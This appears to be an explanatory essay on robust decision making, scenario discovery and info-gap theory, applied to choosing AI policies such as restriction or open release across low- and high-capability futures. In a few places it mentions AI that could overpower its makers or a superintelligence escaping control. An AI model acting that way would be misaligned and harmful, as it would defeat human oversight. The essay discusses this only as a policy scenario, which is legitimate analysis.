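# Robust decision making and the search for AI interventions that are good in every scenario

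## Choosing actions without knowing how capable AI can become

Robust decision making (RDM) is a procedure from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for testing plans against many simulated futures and revising them where they fail. It is one of a family of methods for choosing an action when nobody can confidently predict which future will occur. Engineers and climate analysts use such methods to plan flood defences and water supplies. People working on AI strategy often use a looser version of the idea, recommending policies that they expect to help however the technology develops.

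Some interventions, however, would help if AI can far surpass people and would do harm if it cannot. Choosing among them requires either taking a view on the capability ceiling or finding a way to avoid taking one. The capability ceiling is the highest level of ability, or of effect on the world, that AI can reach, regardless of when. Ability and effect can differ, because a system might reason better than every living scientist and still change the world only as fast as clinical trials, factories and legislatures allow. At the end of 2026, most of the current debate is about effects.

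### A late arrival is not a low ceiling

Forecasts of advanced AI mostly estimate when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that reviews the main forecasting methods, summarises a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median estimates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Neither estimate covers how much more capable than people the machines would then become, or what they could do with that advantage.

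The advice in the RAND report has the same slant. It recommends technical expertise in government, capacity to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capability trends and forums for international coordination, as investments that hold up "whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050", or by a different technical route. A policy of restricting access to powerful models could pass this test without anyone noticing that its value depends on how capable AI can become. If AI can eventually overpower its makers, the benefits of restriction may outweigh its drawbacks whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, though the date would affect when those benefits come. If AI never can, the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits in either case.

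Two of the positions that Sarma and colleagues describe come close to a low ceiling on AI capability. "Economic skeptics" accept that very capable AI may arrive soon but expect regulation, the slow reorganisation of firms and political opposition to delay economic transformation until the 2040s or later. Believers in a "persistent bottleneck" think that AI might take a decade or more to go from automating all research and development to substantially exceeding people in virtually every domain. Both views are still about timing rather than a permanent limit. A slow enough rise resembles a low ceiling for a while because it leaves time to change course, but the difference matters for any action that people cannot undo.

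### The two worlds at the end of 2026

The low-ceiling world is a future in which AI is powerful but real-world bottlenecks, unpredictability and slow adoption limit its effects, so people stay in charge of it as they did of earlier technologies. A simpler version, in which AI stays below human experts at hard reasoning, is no longer tenable. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Williams (2026), in *An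 Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in the six months leading up to the proof, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and released 706 significant results at once.

The version that survives can be true even if AI reasons well. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but doubt that this will lead to power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy has to come from trials on people and organisations, and societies will not let AI developers run as many of these as they like. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to go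 through the loop of practice and improvement that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, went through in a few hours by playing against itself. Some outcomes also contain "irreducible error", noise that no reasoner can remove. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interest.

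The remaining limit on AI's effects is slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. Electric power didn't show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it.

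Narayanan restated the claim in a September 2026 note, after Anthropic published a chart showing how much of the company's work AI now does. He expects that even fully automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs will not cause a sudden break, because people will still do the work that falls between tasks and can't be specified well enough to hand over. He writes that "the bottlenecks are external," and he does not base his case on the weaknesses in creativity and judgement that his team has measured in AI agents, because developers may soon overcome them.

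The Riemann proof is weak evidence against this claim because mathematics has none of the bottlenecks in question. A proof needs no trial on human subjects and contains no noise, and this one took a day to verify. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already cautioned readers against accepting their thesis out of disappointment with GPT-5, an OpenAI model. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does little to weaken the thesis. The proof still weakens it somewhat, because the original essay also predicted that AI can far outperform people on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, and that prediction now looks less safe. Forecasting and persuasion, the two areas the essay names, would test that prediction better than mathematics does.

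The high-ceiling world is a future in which AI far exceeds people at nearly everything and can act on that advantage. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for the first of these conditions. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants that current models can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do his video editor's job. He still expects AI to become very good at AI research because, like mathematics, it has quick measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Automated research would then make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects this to produce AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly by 2027. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that the deep-learning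 pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, together with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

It is harder to say whether such systems could act on their advantage. People who expect rapid diffusion answer the comparison with electricity by pointing out that a dynamo could not work on the obstacles to its own adoption, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could adapt itself to each organisation and learn on the job. Sarma and colleagues think this may not be settled until people can observe systems far more capable than today's. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows that his framework holds only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

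### Four actions in two worlds

A sign reversal occurs when an intervention is better than not acting in one scenario and worse in another. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI, might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it concentrates the market and makes the ordinary risks worse. Releasing models openly, for anyone to download and modify, builds resilience if AI is a normal technology but could let a superintelligence escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can work here. A partial restriction may be too weak to contain a superintelligence and still strong enough to entrench the largest firms.

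Each entry in the table below is the value of an action relative to inaction, in arbitrary units. The numbers are invented and are not evidence about real policies.

| Action (invented values) | Low-ceiling world | High-ceiling world |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to powerful models | −20 | +100 |
| Open release | +30 | −60 |
| Mandatory transparency and incident reporting | +10 | +20 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |

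Restriction and open release reverse their signs, in opposite directions. Reporting keeps its sign but is the best action in neither world.

### What each decision rule picks

An action's expected value is the average of its values across scenarios, weighted by each scenario's probability. If p is the probability of the high-ceiling world, restriction has an expected value of (1 − p) × (−20) + p × 100. When p is 0.5, this is 40, compared with 15 for reporting and −15 for open release, so someone maximising expected value would restrict access. When p is 0.1, the order reverses, with open release at 21, reporting at 11 and restriction at −8.

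The choice therefore depends on p, which the parties dispute. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model or the value of the outcomes. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a lecture that uses flood planning as its example, puts it at the far end of a scale that starts with certainty and passes through probabilities from good data and then probabilities from expert judgement. He cites an older argument by Robert Lempert and Michael Schlesinger that whoever controls the probability assumptions controls the policy conclusion. In the invented table, for example, lowering the probability from 50 per cent to 10 per cent changes the conclusion.

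AI policy fits each part of the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the probabilities are unknown because AI risk has no reference class of similar past events, as car insurers have, and no exact model, as poker players have. They add that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The dispute over bottlenecks is about which model is right. People also disagree about values. Some count extinction as the loss of every life that might have followed, while others hold that a state may not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject, and nobody knows how much weight to give a violation of that principle.

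The forecasting record gives limited help. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had put a 10 per cent chance on another Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2026. Events given a 10 per cent chance do sometimes happen, so a single one doesn't show that the forecasters judged badly. Telling good judgement from bad would require many resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks them.

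Several rules can select an action without a stated p. One of them, maximin, selects the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes in the table are −20 for restriction, −60 for open release, +10 for reporting and 0 for inaction, so maximin selects reporting. It ignores all better outcomes, so it would still select reporting if restriction were worth a million instead of 100 in the high-ceiling world.

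Regret takes those forgone gains into account. An action's regret in a scenario is the value of the best action for that scenario minus the action's own value. The best action in the low-ceiling world is open release, with a value of 30, and the best in the high-ceiling world is restriction, with a value of 100. The table below lists each action's regrets beside its scores on the other rules.

| Action | Expected value at even odds | Worst outcome | Regret, low ceiling | Regret, high ceiling | Largest regret |
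|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | **40** | −20 | 50 | 0 | **50** |
| Open release | −15 | −60 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Reporting | 15 | **+10** | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 100 |

Minimax regret means choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is restriction, whose largest regret is 50, compared with 80 for reporting. Maximin and minimax regret are both considered cautious, but they lead to opposite choices here because maximin protects against a bad outcome, while minimax regret protects against missing a much better one.

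A "no-regret" policy can still have regret in the technical sense. In ordinary usage, the term means a policy that helps, or at least does no harm, in every scenario considered, and Narayanan and Kapoor use it for measures such as transparency requirements and incident reporting. Reporting fits this definition in the table because its value is positive in both worlds. But its technical regret in the high-ceiling world is 80, the difference between its modest benefit and the large benefit restriction would have brought.

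Minimax regret is odd in its own way, because its answer can depend on actions nobody takes. Suppose we add a fifth option worth +130 in the low-ceiling world and −200 in the high-ceiling one. Restriction's largest regret rises to 150 and reporting's to 120, so the rule now picks reporting, even though the payoffs of restriction and reporting haven't changed and the new option has the largest regret of all, at 300.

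Under robust satisficing, the preferred action is the one that is good enough, by a set standard, in the most scenarios. If the standard is +10, reporting meets it in both worlds, restriction and open release each meet it in one, and inaction meets it in neither. If the standard is 0, inaction ties with reporting. If it is +50, restriction is preferred because no other action reaches that level in either world. Doss-Gollin calls the standard a value judgement, and in AI policy it would be contentious, since someone who fears extinction and someone who fears monopoly would be unlikely to set it at the same level.

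His flood example also has sign reversals. A low dike gains $9 million if the sea rises little and loses $6 million if it rises a lot, while a high dike loses $2 million in the first case and gains $8 million in the second. A medium dike gains $3 million, $4 million and $1 million under low, middling and high seas. Maximin and minimax regret both choose it, because it never loses money and never falls more than $7 million short of the best choice. Reporting resembles the medium dike in the AI table, but it falls 80 short of the best choice in one scenario, so the two rules disagree. According to Doss-Gollin, such disagreement is possible because the ranking of the actions changes from one scenario to another. Rankings can change without any change of sign, so a policy that everyone agrees is beneficial may still be the wrong choice.

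The table overstates how much the dispute matters because it treats the four actions as alternatives, when a government can both require reporting and restrict access. If the values simply added, doing both would be worth −10 in the low-ceiling world and +120 in the high-ceiling world. Reporting would then belong in every package, but the argument over restriction would be unchanged.

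## Robust decision making: testing plans against many futures

A table with only two futures, like the invented one above, leaves out most of what decides whether a policy works, such as how well officials enforce it and how quickly firms abroad copy the technology. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND use thousands of futures instead. A computer model fills in the values, and the analysts then look for the conditions under which a plan fails.

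### The case against planning from a prediction

Most quantitative advice to governments follows a sequence that Lempert's group calls "predict then act". Analysts make a best estimate of future conditions, or assign probabilities to several possibilities, and rank the options accordingly. *Transportation Planning for Uncertain Times* (Lempert, Popper and Calvo Hernandez, 2022), a guide for American transport agencies, illustrates this with two bets on the roll of a die. One pays $30 on a six and nothing otherwise, and the other pays as many dollars as the die shows. The expected returns are $5 and $3.50, and nobody disputes them because everyone knows the six outcomes and gives each a probability of one in six. Lempert and his co-authors think prediction is the right tool for problems like this.

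They object to using it where those conditions don't hold. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe two ways it then fails. If people distrust the forecast, they argue about projections instead of solutions, because they can see that the assumptions determine the recommendation. If they trust it, they may choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. Analysts usually finish by varying an assumption or two to see whether the ranking of options changes, but when uncertainty is deep, this tends to show that many different ones might be best.

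RDM therefore starts from a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail. Nobody can confidently predict how much rain will fall on California in 2040, but we can be much more confident in a statement such as "this plan fails if rainfall drops by a tenth", provided that the model is right about the effects of a drop in rainfall. Lempert and his co-authors describe a public meeting at which someone asked a planning director at a large California water district whether he trusted his climate models. He replied that the agency did not necessarily trust them, but would have confidence in its contingency plans once the analysis was complete. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes the goal as choosing actions that manage uncertainty, instead of relying on science to remove it.

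The approach grew out of work at RAND in the early 1990s. In 1993 Steven Bankes argued for exploratory modelling, running a simulation under many assumptions to see what follows from each, without treating any one run as a forecast. Lempert, Bankes and Michael Schlesinger applied the idea to climate policy in 1996, and a 2003 book by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set out the full method. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, writes that the method also draws on decision analysis, scenarios and assumption-based planning, a RAND technique for finding the assumptions a plan depends on.

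Lempert's recent work is about public trust as much as computing. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that the "Great Acceleration", the unprecedented growth in human activity and its effects on the planet that began about 75 years ago, has made some kind of societal transformation inevitable. He also argues that experts who keep offering predictions at such a time often undermine trust. He thinks that experts, officials and the public could repair their relations by testing plans together.

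### The procedure

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, is a good example of the steps because using them led it to change its plan. Its 2005 plan proposed to meet growing demand by pumping 75 per cent more groundwater and using 600 per cent more recycled water, but did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND began helping the agency revisit the plan, and Lempert and colleagues describe what followed in their 2013 brief.

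The participants first frame the decision by listing four things, which RAND labels X, L, R and M. X stands for the uncertain factors outside the decision makers' control, which here included the future climate, the price of imported water and the spread of water-saving technology. L stands for policy levers, the actions they can take, such as storing surplus water in wet years. R stands for the relationships that connect actions and circumstances to results, usually a computer model. M stands for the measures of success. The agency's measure was the cost of supplying water plus the cost of any shortages, and it counted the plan as failing if the total was at least 20 per cent above its best estimate.

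Next, the analysts run the plan through many futures, each one combination of values for the uncertain factors. The 2005 water plan failed in 120 of 200 futures. RDM uses these results to find out what the failures have in common. Running a model many times is not enough to make an analysis RDM. As Lempert and colleagues point out in the transport guide, an analyst could use the same results to calculate expected values and choose the best plan, which would still be predicting and then acting.

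In the water study, RAND varied six factors and found that the plan became expensive when three conditions occurred together: rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the share of it soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change reduced imports by more than the agency expected. If any one of these was absent, the plan did reasonably well. Managers could agree that this combination was the one to worry about, even though they would never have agreed on a climate forecast.

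The analysts then compare ways to reduce the weakness. Keeping the same near-term actions, but checking supply against demand every five years and correcting any large gap, cut the failures from 120 to about 30. Adopting every available improvement at once removed nearly all the failures, but it would have been the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose a middle course of regular checks and some immediate spending on recycling and storage, which failed in 25 futures. In principle, the participants test each revised plan the same way until they find one they are willing to adopt. RAND reports that even ratepayers who were doubtful about climate change supported the result, although this is RAND's account of its own project.

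Analysts can bring in probabilities late in the procedure, by working out how likely a future would have to be for one option to beat another. In the invented AI table, open release has the highest expected value if the probability of the high-ceiling world is below 0.2. Reporting has the highest between 0.2 and about 0.27, and restriction has the highest above that. Two people who put the probability at 0.4 and 0.9 don't need to settle their disagreement, since both should prefer restriction, but they do have a reason to argue with someone who puts it at 0.1, who should prefer open release. Lempert also compared robust plans with optimal ones in a 2007 study with Myles Collins.

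A case about terrorism insurance comes closer to the problem of interventions that help in some worlds and do harm in others. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress promised to pay part of insurers' losses from very large attacks if they kept selling terrorism insurance. In 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the law, and wanted to know whether renewal would cost taxpayers money or save it. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the two most important were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the amount a future Congress would pay to uninsured property owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded that the law would be costly. RAND found that the law saved money at almost any other level of compensation.

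Congress renewed the law. RAND believes its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but the vote alone does not show how much. For the present question, RAND's more useful result is the boundary it drew between conditions in which the law saved public money and conditions in which it cost money. RAND identified the two factors that determined which outcome occurred. The official analyses missed the reversal because they fixed one of those factors at zero.

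People can also disagree about what counts as success. Lempert's lecture *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (2021) addresses this using an imaginary town on a pristine lake. A proposed development would benefit some residents and harm others, and nobody knows how much pollution would tip the lake into decline. Lempert runs the analysis separately for three worldviews, which he calls hierarchist, egalitarian and individualist. He then measures how far each group's preferred policy falls short by the others' standards, and searches for policies that do fairly well by all three. One candidate keeps regulation constant until the development becomes clean enough. The example shows that such a search is possible, but real opponents may value things that no common policy can provide.

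### Sacramento's transport plan

The Sacramento Area Council of Governments plans transport for the region around California's capital. For its 2016 plan, it compared three patterns of housing and transport investment, and its board chose one with more compact housing and more growth near frequent public transport. All three assumed the same population growth, so the council had compared its policies under only one future. Lempert, Syme and colleagues (2020), in *Meeting Climate, Mobility, and Equity Goals in Transportation Planning Under Wide-Ranging Scenarios*, tested the chosen plan against many other futures.

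The council's own travel model was too slow for thousands of runs. The team built a simpler one that sorts residents into 450 groups by age, income, housing density and distance from public transport, and estimates how much each group will travel. Smith (2019), in *Sacramento Area Council of Governments Peer Review*, sets out the four goals, all expressed as daily totals for 2036:

- less than 16,400 metric tons of greenhouse gases from passenger vehicles;
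- less than 13,100 metric tons by the formula in a state law, SB 375, which ignores fuel prices, fuel efficiency and new technology;
- more than 11.8 million trips by residents;
- more than 3.75 million trips by people on low and middle incomes.

The team then ran the plan through 10,000 futures, varying the seven factors in the table below. The last column gives the values at which the plan tended to meet all four goals.

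| Factor in 2036 | Lowest value | Council's assumption | Highest value | Plan tends to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol price per gallon | $1 | $4.70 | $8 | below $4.70 |
| Miles per gallon of petrol cars | 15 | 28.2 | 50 | above 22 |
| Growth in employment | 21% | 49% | 61% | 40% to 55% |
| Change in driving when its cost rises by 1% | −0.762% | −0.24% | −0.026% | a fall of more than 0.17% |
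| Change in driving when the economy grows by 1% | 0.6% | 0.65% | 0.7% | little influence |
| Share of electric cars and plug-in hybrids | 0% | 13% | 40% | little influence |
| Whether millennials go on driving less as they age (0 to 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | little influence |

The plan met all four goals in 12 per cent of the futures. McCahill (2020), in *Planning for an uncertain future*, reports that it satisfied the state emissions law in about 80 per cent of them and the target for trips in only about 30 per cent. The two aims often conflict, because conditions that encourage travel also tend to raise emissions. The plan was especially likely to fail under three conditions. People made too few trips when petrol cost more than $4.70 a gallon, and emissions were too high when petrol cars averaged less than 22 miles per gallon or employment grew by more than 55 per cent.

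The council's own assumption about the price of petrol lies exactly on the edge of failure because the team set each target at the level the council had originally forecast for the plan. At that forecast, the plan exactly meets its targets, so even a small change in the wrong direction can make it miss. The low success rate therefore reflects how tight the targets were as well as how fragile the plan was, and looser targets would have produced a higher rate from the same 10,000 runs.

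The team also explored remedies, including replacing the petrol tax with a charge for each mile driven, and promoting electric cars. McCahill reports that in the futures with inefficient petrol cars, promoting electric ones could double the share in which the plan met its goals, but only to around 5 per cent. The result shows that a factor with little influence across the whole sample can matter within one part of it.

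Lempert and colleagues write in the transport guide that the council used the results to understand the plan's weaknesses and examine possible responses, but they report no change to the plan the board had adopted. Transport modellers from other agencies who reviewed the study asked what an elected board would do with such information. According to Smith, the most immediate use they saw was helping professional planners think about uncertainty. The American Planning Association's *A Framework to Strengthen Transportation Planning* notes that Lempert and his co-authors recommended running RDM alongside the usual forecasts. The Sacramento case is therefore good evidence that the method can find weaknesses in a serious plan, though the Inland Empire case is better evidence that an organisation will act on them.

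### How scenario discovery finds the failures

A person can't find patterns by reading through 10,000 simulated futures, so scenario discovery uses algorithms to find the combinations of conditions under which a plan fails or, as in Sacramento, succeeds. RAND developed it in the early 2000s, partly because the older practice of writing three or four scenarios by hand could look arbitrary or biased. Scenario discovery derives the scenarios from the analysis instead. In Sacramento, "high petrol price" became a scenario because the plan tended to fail when petrol was expensive.

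The most common algorithm is the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999 as a general tool for data analysis. If each uncertain factor is an axis, each simulated future is a point. PRIM starts with a box around all the points. It tests cutting a thin slice off each side of the box, keeps the cut that most increases the proportion of failures among the remaining points, and repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, so one poor cut removes few points. When further cuts no longer help, PRIM tests adding thin slices back, in case earlier cuts removed too much. An analyst can then set aside the futures in the finished box and run the algorithm again to look for a second cluster of failures.

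The result is a short list of conditions, such as "petrol above $4.70", that people can discuss without knowing how the algorithm works. In a 2010 paper, Benjamin Bryant and Lempert judged such boxes by three measures. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Interpretability is how easily people can understand the result, and analysts usually approximate it by counting the boxes and the conditions that define them.

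Suppose a model simulates 1,000 futures for an invented plan to license the most powerful AI systems. The plan fails if it leaves people worse off than they would be with no licences, which is a sign reversal. It fails in 200 futures. PRIM finds a box of 180 futures, 150 of them failures, in which the capability ceiling is low and outsiders copy the leading systems quickly. Adding a third condition, that a few licensed firms dominate the market, shrinks the box to 100 futures, of which 95 are failures.

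| Box (invented figures) | Conditions | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density | Failure rate outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% | none outside |
| Wider box | 2 | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% | 6% |
| Tighter box | 3 | 100 | 95 | 47.5% | 95% | 12% |

Which box is better depends on the claim someone wants to make. A critic who says that licensing backfires under certain conditions needs high density, and the tighter box supports that claim with only five exceptions. A government that wants to know where licensing is safe needs high coverage, because it will be relying on the futures outside the box. Licensing fails in 105 of the 900 futures outside the tighter box, compared with 50 of the 820 outside the wider one.

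On real data, the most accurate box can be hard to explain. EMA Workbench's tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies PRIM to the data from Bryant and Lempert's paper, in which 89 of 882 simulated cases are of interest. The first box contains 45 cases, all of interest, so its density is 100 per cent and its coverage is 51 per cent. But the box is defined by limits on six factors, more than most committees could keep in mind at once. PRIM records every box it produces along the way, so the analyst can go back to a looser one with fewer conditions. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, note that improving one of the three measures often makes another worse, and that analysts have to use judgement to choose among the candidates.

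### Weaknesses and replies

The results depend on which futures the analyst samples. In the licensing example, suppose the analyst doubles the range of capability ceilings by adding higher ones, at which the plan never fails. If the new sample again contains 1,000 futures spread evenly over the range, about half of them will fall within the old range, and the number of failures will drop from 200 to about 100. The plan will appear to fail half as often, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

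Users of the method reply that these counts are not probabilities. Smith notes that meeting Sacramento's goals in 12 per cent of futures does not mean a 12 per cent chance of meeting them. This is a good defence of the boundaries that scenario discovery finds. In the example, adding higher ceilings does not change the ceiling below which licensing starts to fail. The reply is a weaker defence of choosing between plans by counting failures. The Inland Empire agency preferred a plan with 25 failures to one with 120, and a different sample of futures could have changed the size of that gap. Critics suspect that using such counts implicitly reintroduces probabilities.

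It is worse to leave out a whole region of possible futures, for example by varying the date at which transformative AI arrives but never the capability ceiling. In the transport guide, Lempert and colleagues list too narrow a range of assumptions as a common mistake. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling on the American government, which had been expecting trouble before the attack on Pearl Harbor: "We just expected wrong." They recommend searching deliberately for conditions that would make the plan fail. That helps when the analyst has given a known factor too narrow a range, but no algorithm can vary a factor that isn't in the model. The Sacramento reviewers thought that the largest uncertainties could come from changes in politics, land use, the climate and the need to travel, for instance if people shop online. The study's seven factors did not include changes in the political climate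 or a shift to online shopping.

The model can also be wrong. Lempert, Syme and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted their simple Sacramento model to a single run of the council's larger one, and that a fuller analysis would need a model that includes feedbacks and represents geography properly. Some reviewers worried about building one statistical approximation on top of another. The usual reply is that an exploratory model only has to show what follows from a set of assumptions, and even a simple one can reveal a weakness that planners have overlooked.

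That reply is convincing when the model shows a failure, because planners can then check by other means whether the failure is real. It is much less convincing when the model shows none, because a plan that could fail through a process the model leaves out, such as drivers moving house to escape congestion, can pass every run. RDM is therefore better at showing that a plan is fragile than at showing that it is robust. Analysts can reduce the problem by running several models with different assumptions about how the world works, as the definition of deep uncertainty already suggests, but they rarely have several to choose from.

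The boxes can be unreliable. PRIM cuts parallel to the axes, so it can only approximate a diagonal boundary, such as one where a plan fails whenever the sum of copying speed and enforcement weakness passes a threshold. If two possible cuts are almost equally good, a slightly different sample may also change which one PRIM chooses, and analysts may then identify a different factor as the cause of failure.

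Ter Horst and colleagues review several proposed repairs. Running PRIM on many altered versions of the data and combining the results makes the boxes more dependable. Rotating the data before cutting helps with some diagonal boundaries, but it handles categories badly and produces conditions on mixtures of factors, which are harder to explain to a committee. Ter Horst and colleagues also tested an algorithm that makes slanted cuts, and it did no better than PRIM or a standard decision tree. They found that earlier comparisons had relied on improvised test cases, so there is little general evidence about which algorithm to trust. A sensible precaution is to check whether the same conditions appear in a fresh sample before basing a policy on them.

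### How far the method has reached AI

Few people have tested AI policies this way. In 2023 Max Reddel proposed using an agent-based model, a simulation in which governments, AI companies, campaign groups and users each follow their own rules and respond to one another. An algorithm would search for combinations of policies that cannot be improved on one measure without doing worse on another. Analysts would then test those combinations in tens of thousands of futures to find the ones that do acceptably well in most of them. Reddel sketched two applications, one to fairness and one to existential risk, and described both as rough and preliminary.

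Others have since proposed an open-source model that AI policy institutes could adapt to their own needs. One argument for it is that people cannot write enough scenarios by hand to cover the combinations that matter. A crisis over Taiwan, for example, could begin with a blockade or an invasion. The island's chip factories might survive or not, and the American government might or might not have stockpiled chips. A few more such questions produce more combinations than any group of experts could discuss. The proposal also warns that if many institutes built their strategies on the same model, they would share its mistakes.

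Few simulation studies have followed so far. Apart from a 2026 pilot on government crisis capabilities, most of the published work argues that the method would suit AI. The uncertain factors, the levers and the measures of success are not especially hard to list. A first attempt might vary the capability ceiling, the speed of adoption and the time outsiders need to copy a leading system. It might compare restriction with open release, and measure both deaths from misuse and the market share of the largest firms.

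For advanced AI, the hard part is R, the relationships. Sacramento had a travel model built from data on how people move around the region, and the water study could draw on what hydrologists know about rainfall and aquifers. But Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with those who expect rapid diffusion about how AI's abilities relate to its effects. A modeller who picked either view would be assuming an answer to that dispute.

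The modeller could instead build a model of each view and run the same policies through both. Restriction would presumably fail in much of the low-ceiling model and succeed in much of the high-ceiling one. Both sides would already expect that, so the exceptions would be more informative. Restriction might still help in some low-ceiling futures, perhaps those in which widely available systems make it easier to create a pathogen. It might fail in some high-ceiling futures, perhaps those in which outsiders copy every leading system within months. If such exceptions were common, whether restriction helps or harms would depend as much on the ease of misuse or the speed of copying as on the ceiling, and people can gather evidence about misuse and copying now.

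## Info-gap theory: how wrong an estimate can be before a plan fails

Before RDM analysts can run simulations, someone has to choose a lowest and a highest value for each uncertain factor. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, thinks planners often know too little to do that. His info-gap theory requires neither probabilities nor a worst case. The analyst starts from a best estimate and works out how far it can be wrong before a plan misses a required result.

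### Ben-Haim's case

Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, gives a reason to expect this kind of ignorance. People's behaviour depends on what they know, and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow. Laws fitted to past behaviour will therefore fail at some point, and nobody can say in advance where. He takes this argument from the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper. He adds that probability distributions have the same weakness, especially for the rare events that planners most want to avoid.

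Ben-Haim advises planners to decide what result they need, then choose the option that would still deliver it if their models were badly wrong. Choosing the option with the best predicted outcome instead relies on the prediction being right. Suppose a health service has an established vaccination programme and a promising new one whose side effects are uncertain. The service should keep the established programme if it reliably does what is needed, and switch if it clearly doesn't, since keeping it would then mean certain failure. Because the right choice depends on the result needed, there can be no general rule for or against innovation.

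Planners could instead plan for the worst case, but then they have to say what it is. Ben-Haim accepts that they often can. But scientists who model the climate over many decades, or the effects of a new species on an ecosystem, may have useful models and no defensible limit on how wrong those models are. Planning for everything the laws of science allow would make people uselessly cautious.

### The formula

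An info-gap analysis has three parts. The system model gives the value V(a, u) of an action a when the uncertain quantity is u. The performance requirement, r, is the lowest acceptable V. The uncertainty model is a family of sets, U(h), each containing the values of u within a distance h of the best estimate. Ben-Haim (2024), in *Evidence and uncertainty*, calls h the horizon of uncertainty and requires that U(0) contain only the estimate and that each set contain all the smaller ones. The sets can grow without limit unless the quantity itself is bounded.

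An action's robustness is the largest horizon at which it is still certain to meet the requirement:

ĥ(a, r) = max { h : min V(a, u) ≥ r }, where the minimum is over every u in U(h).

To calculate it, the analyst starts with a small h, finds the action's worst value within that distance of the estimate, and increases h until the worst value falls below r.

Ben-Haim pairs this with a second measure, opportuneness, for people who hope to gain from surprises. It is the smallest horizon at which a windfall, w, becomes possible:

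β(a, w) = min { h : max V(a, u) ≥ w }, where the maximum is over every u in U(h).

High robustness is good because the estimate can be very wrong without causing failure, and low opportuneness is good because even a small error makes a windfall possible. Changing the plan can improve both, or improve one and worsen the other.

### Restriction and reporting

The invented payoff table used earlier provides an example. Let u be the capability ceiling, running from 0 in the low-ceiling world to 1 in the high-ceiling world, and suppose each action's value changes linearly with u. Restricting access to powerful models is then worth −20 + 120u, and mandatory reporting is worth 10 + 10u. If the best estimate of u is 0.6, the predicted values are 52 for restriction and 16 for reporting.

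Suppose a government requires a value of at least 12. Reporting achieves this if the ceiling is at least 0.2, so the estimate can be off by 0.40 before reporting falls short. Restriction needs a ceiling of about 0.27, so it tolerates an error of only 0.33. Reporting is therefore more robust, although its predicted value is less than a third of restriction's. If the government requires 15, reporting needs a ceiling of at least 0.5 and tolerates an error of only 0.10, while restriction still tolerates 0.31.

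| Required value | Error reporting tolerates | Error restriction tolerates | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.43 | Reporting |
| 10 | any | 0.35 | Reporting |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Reporting |
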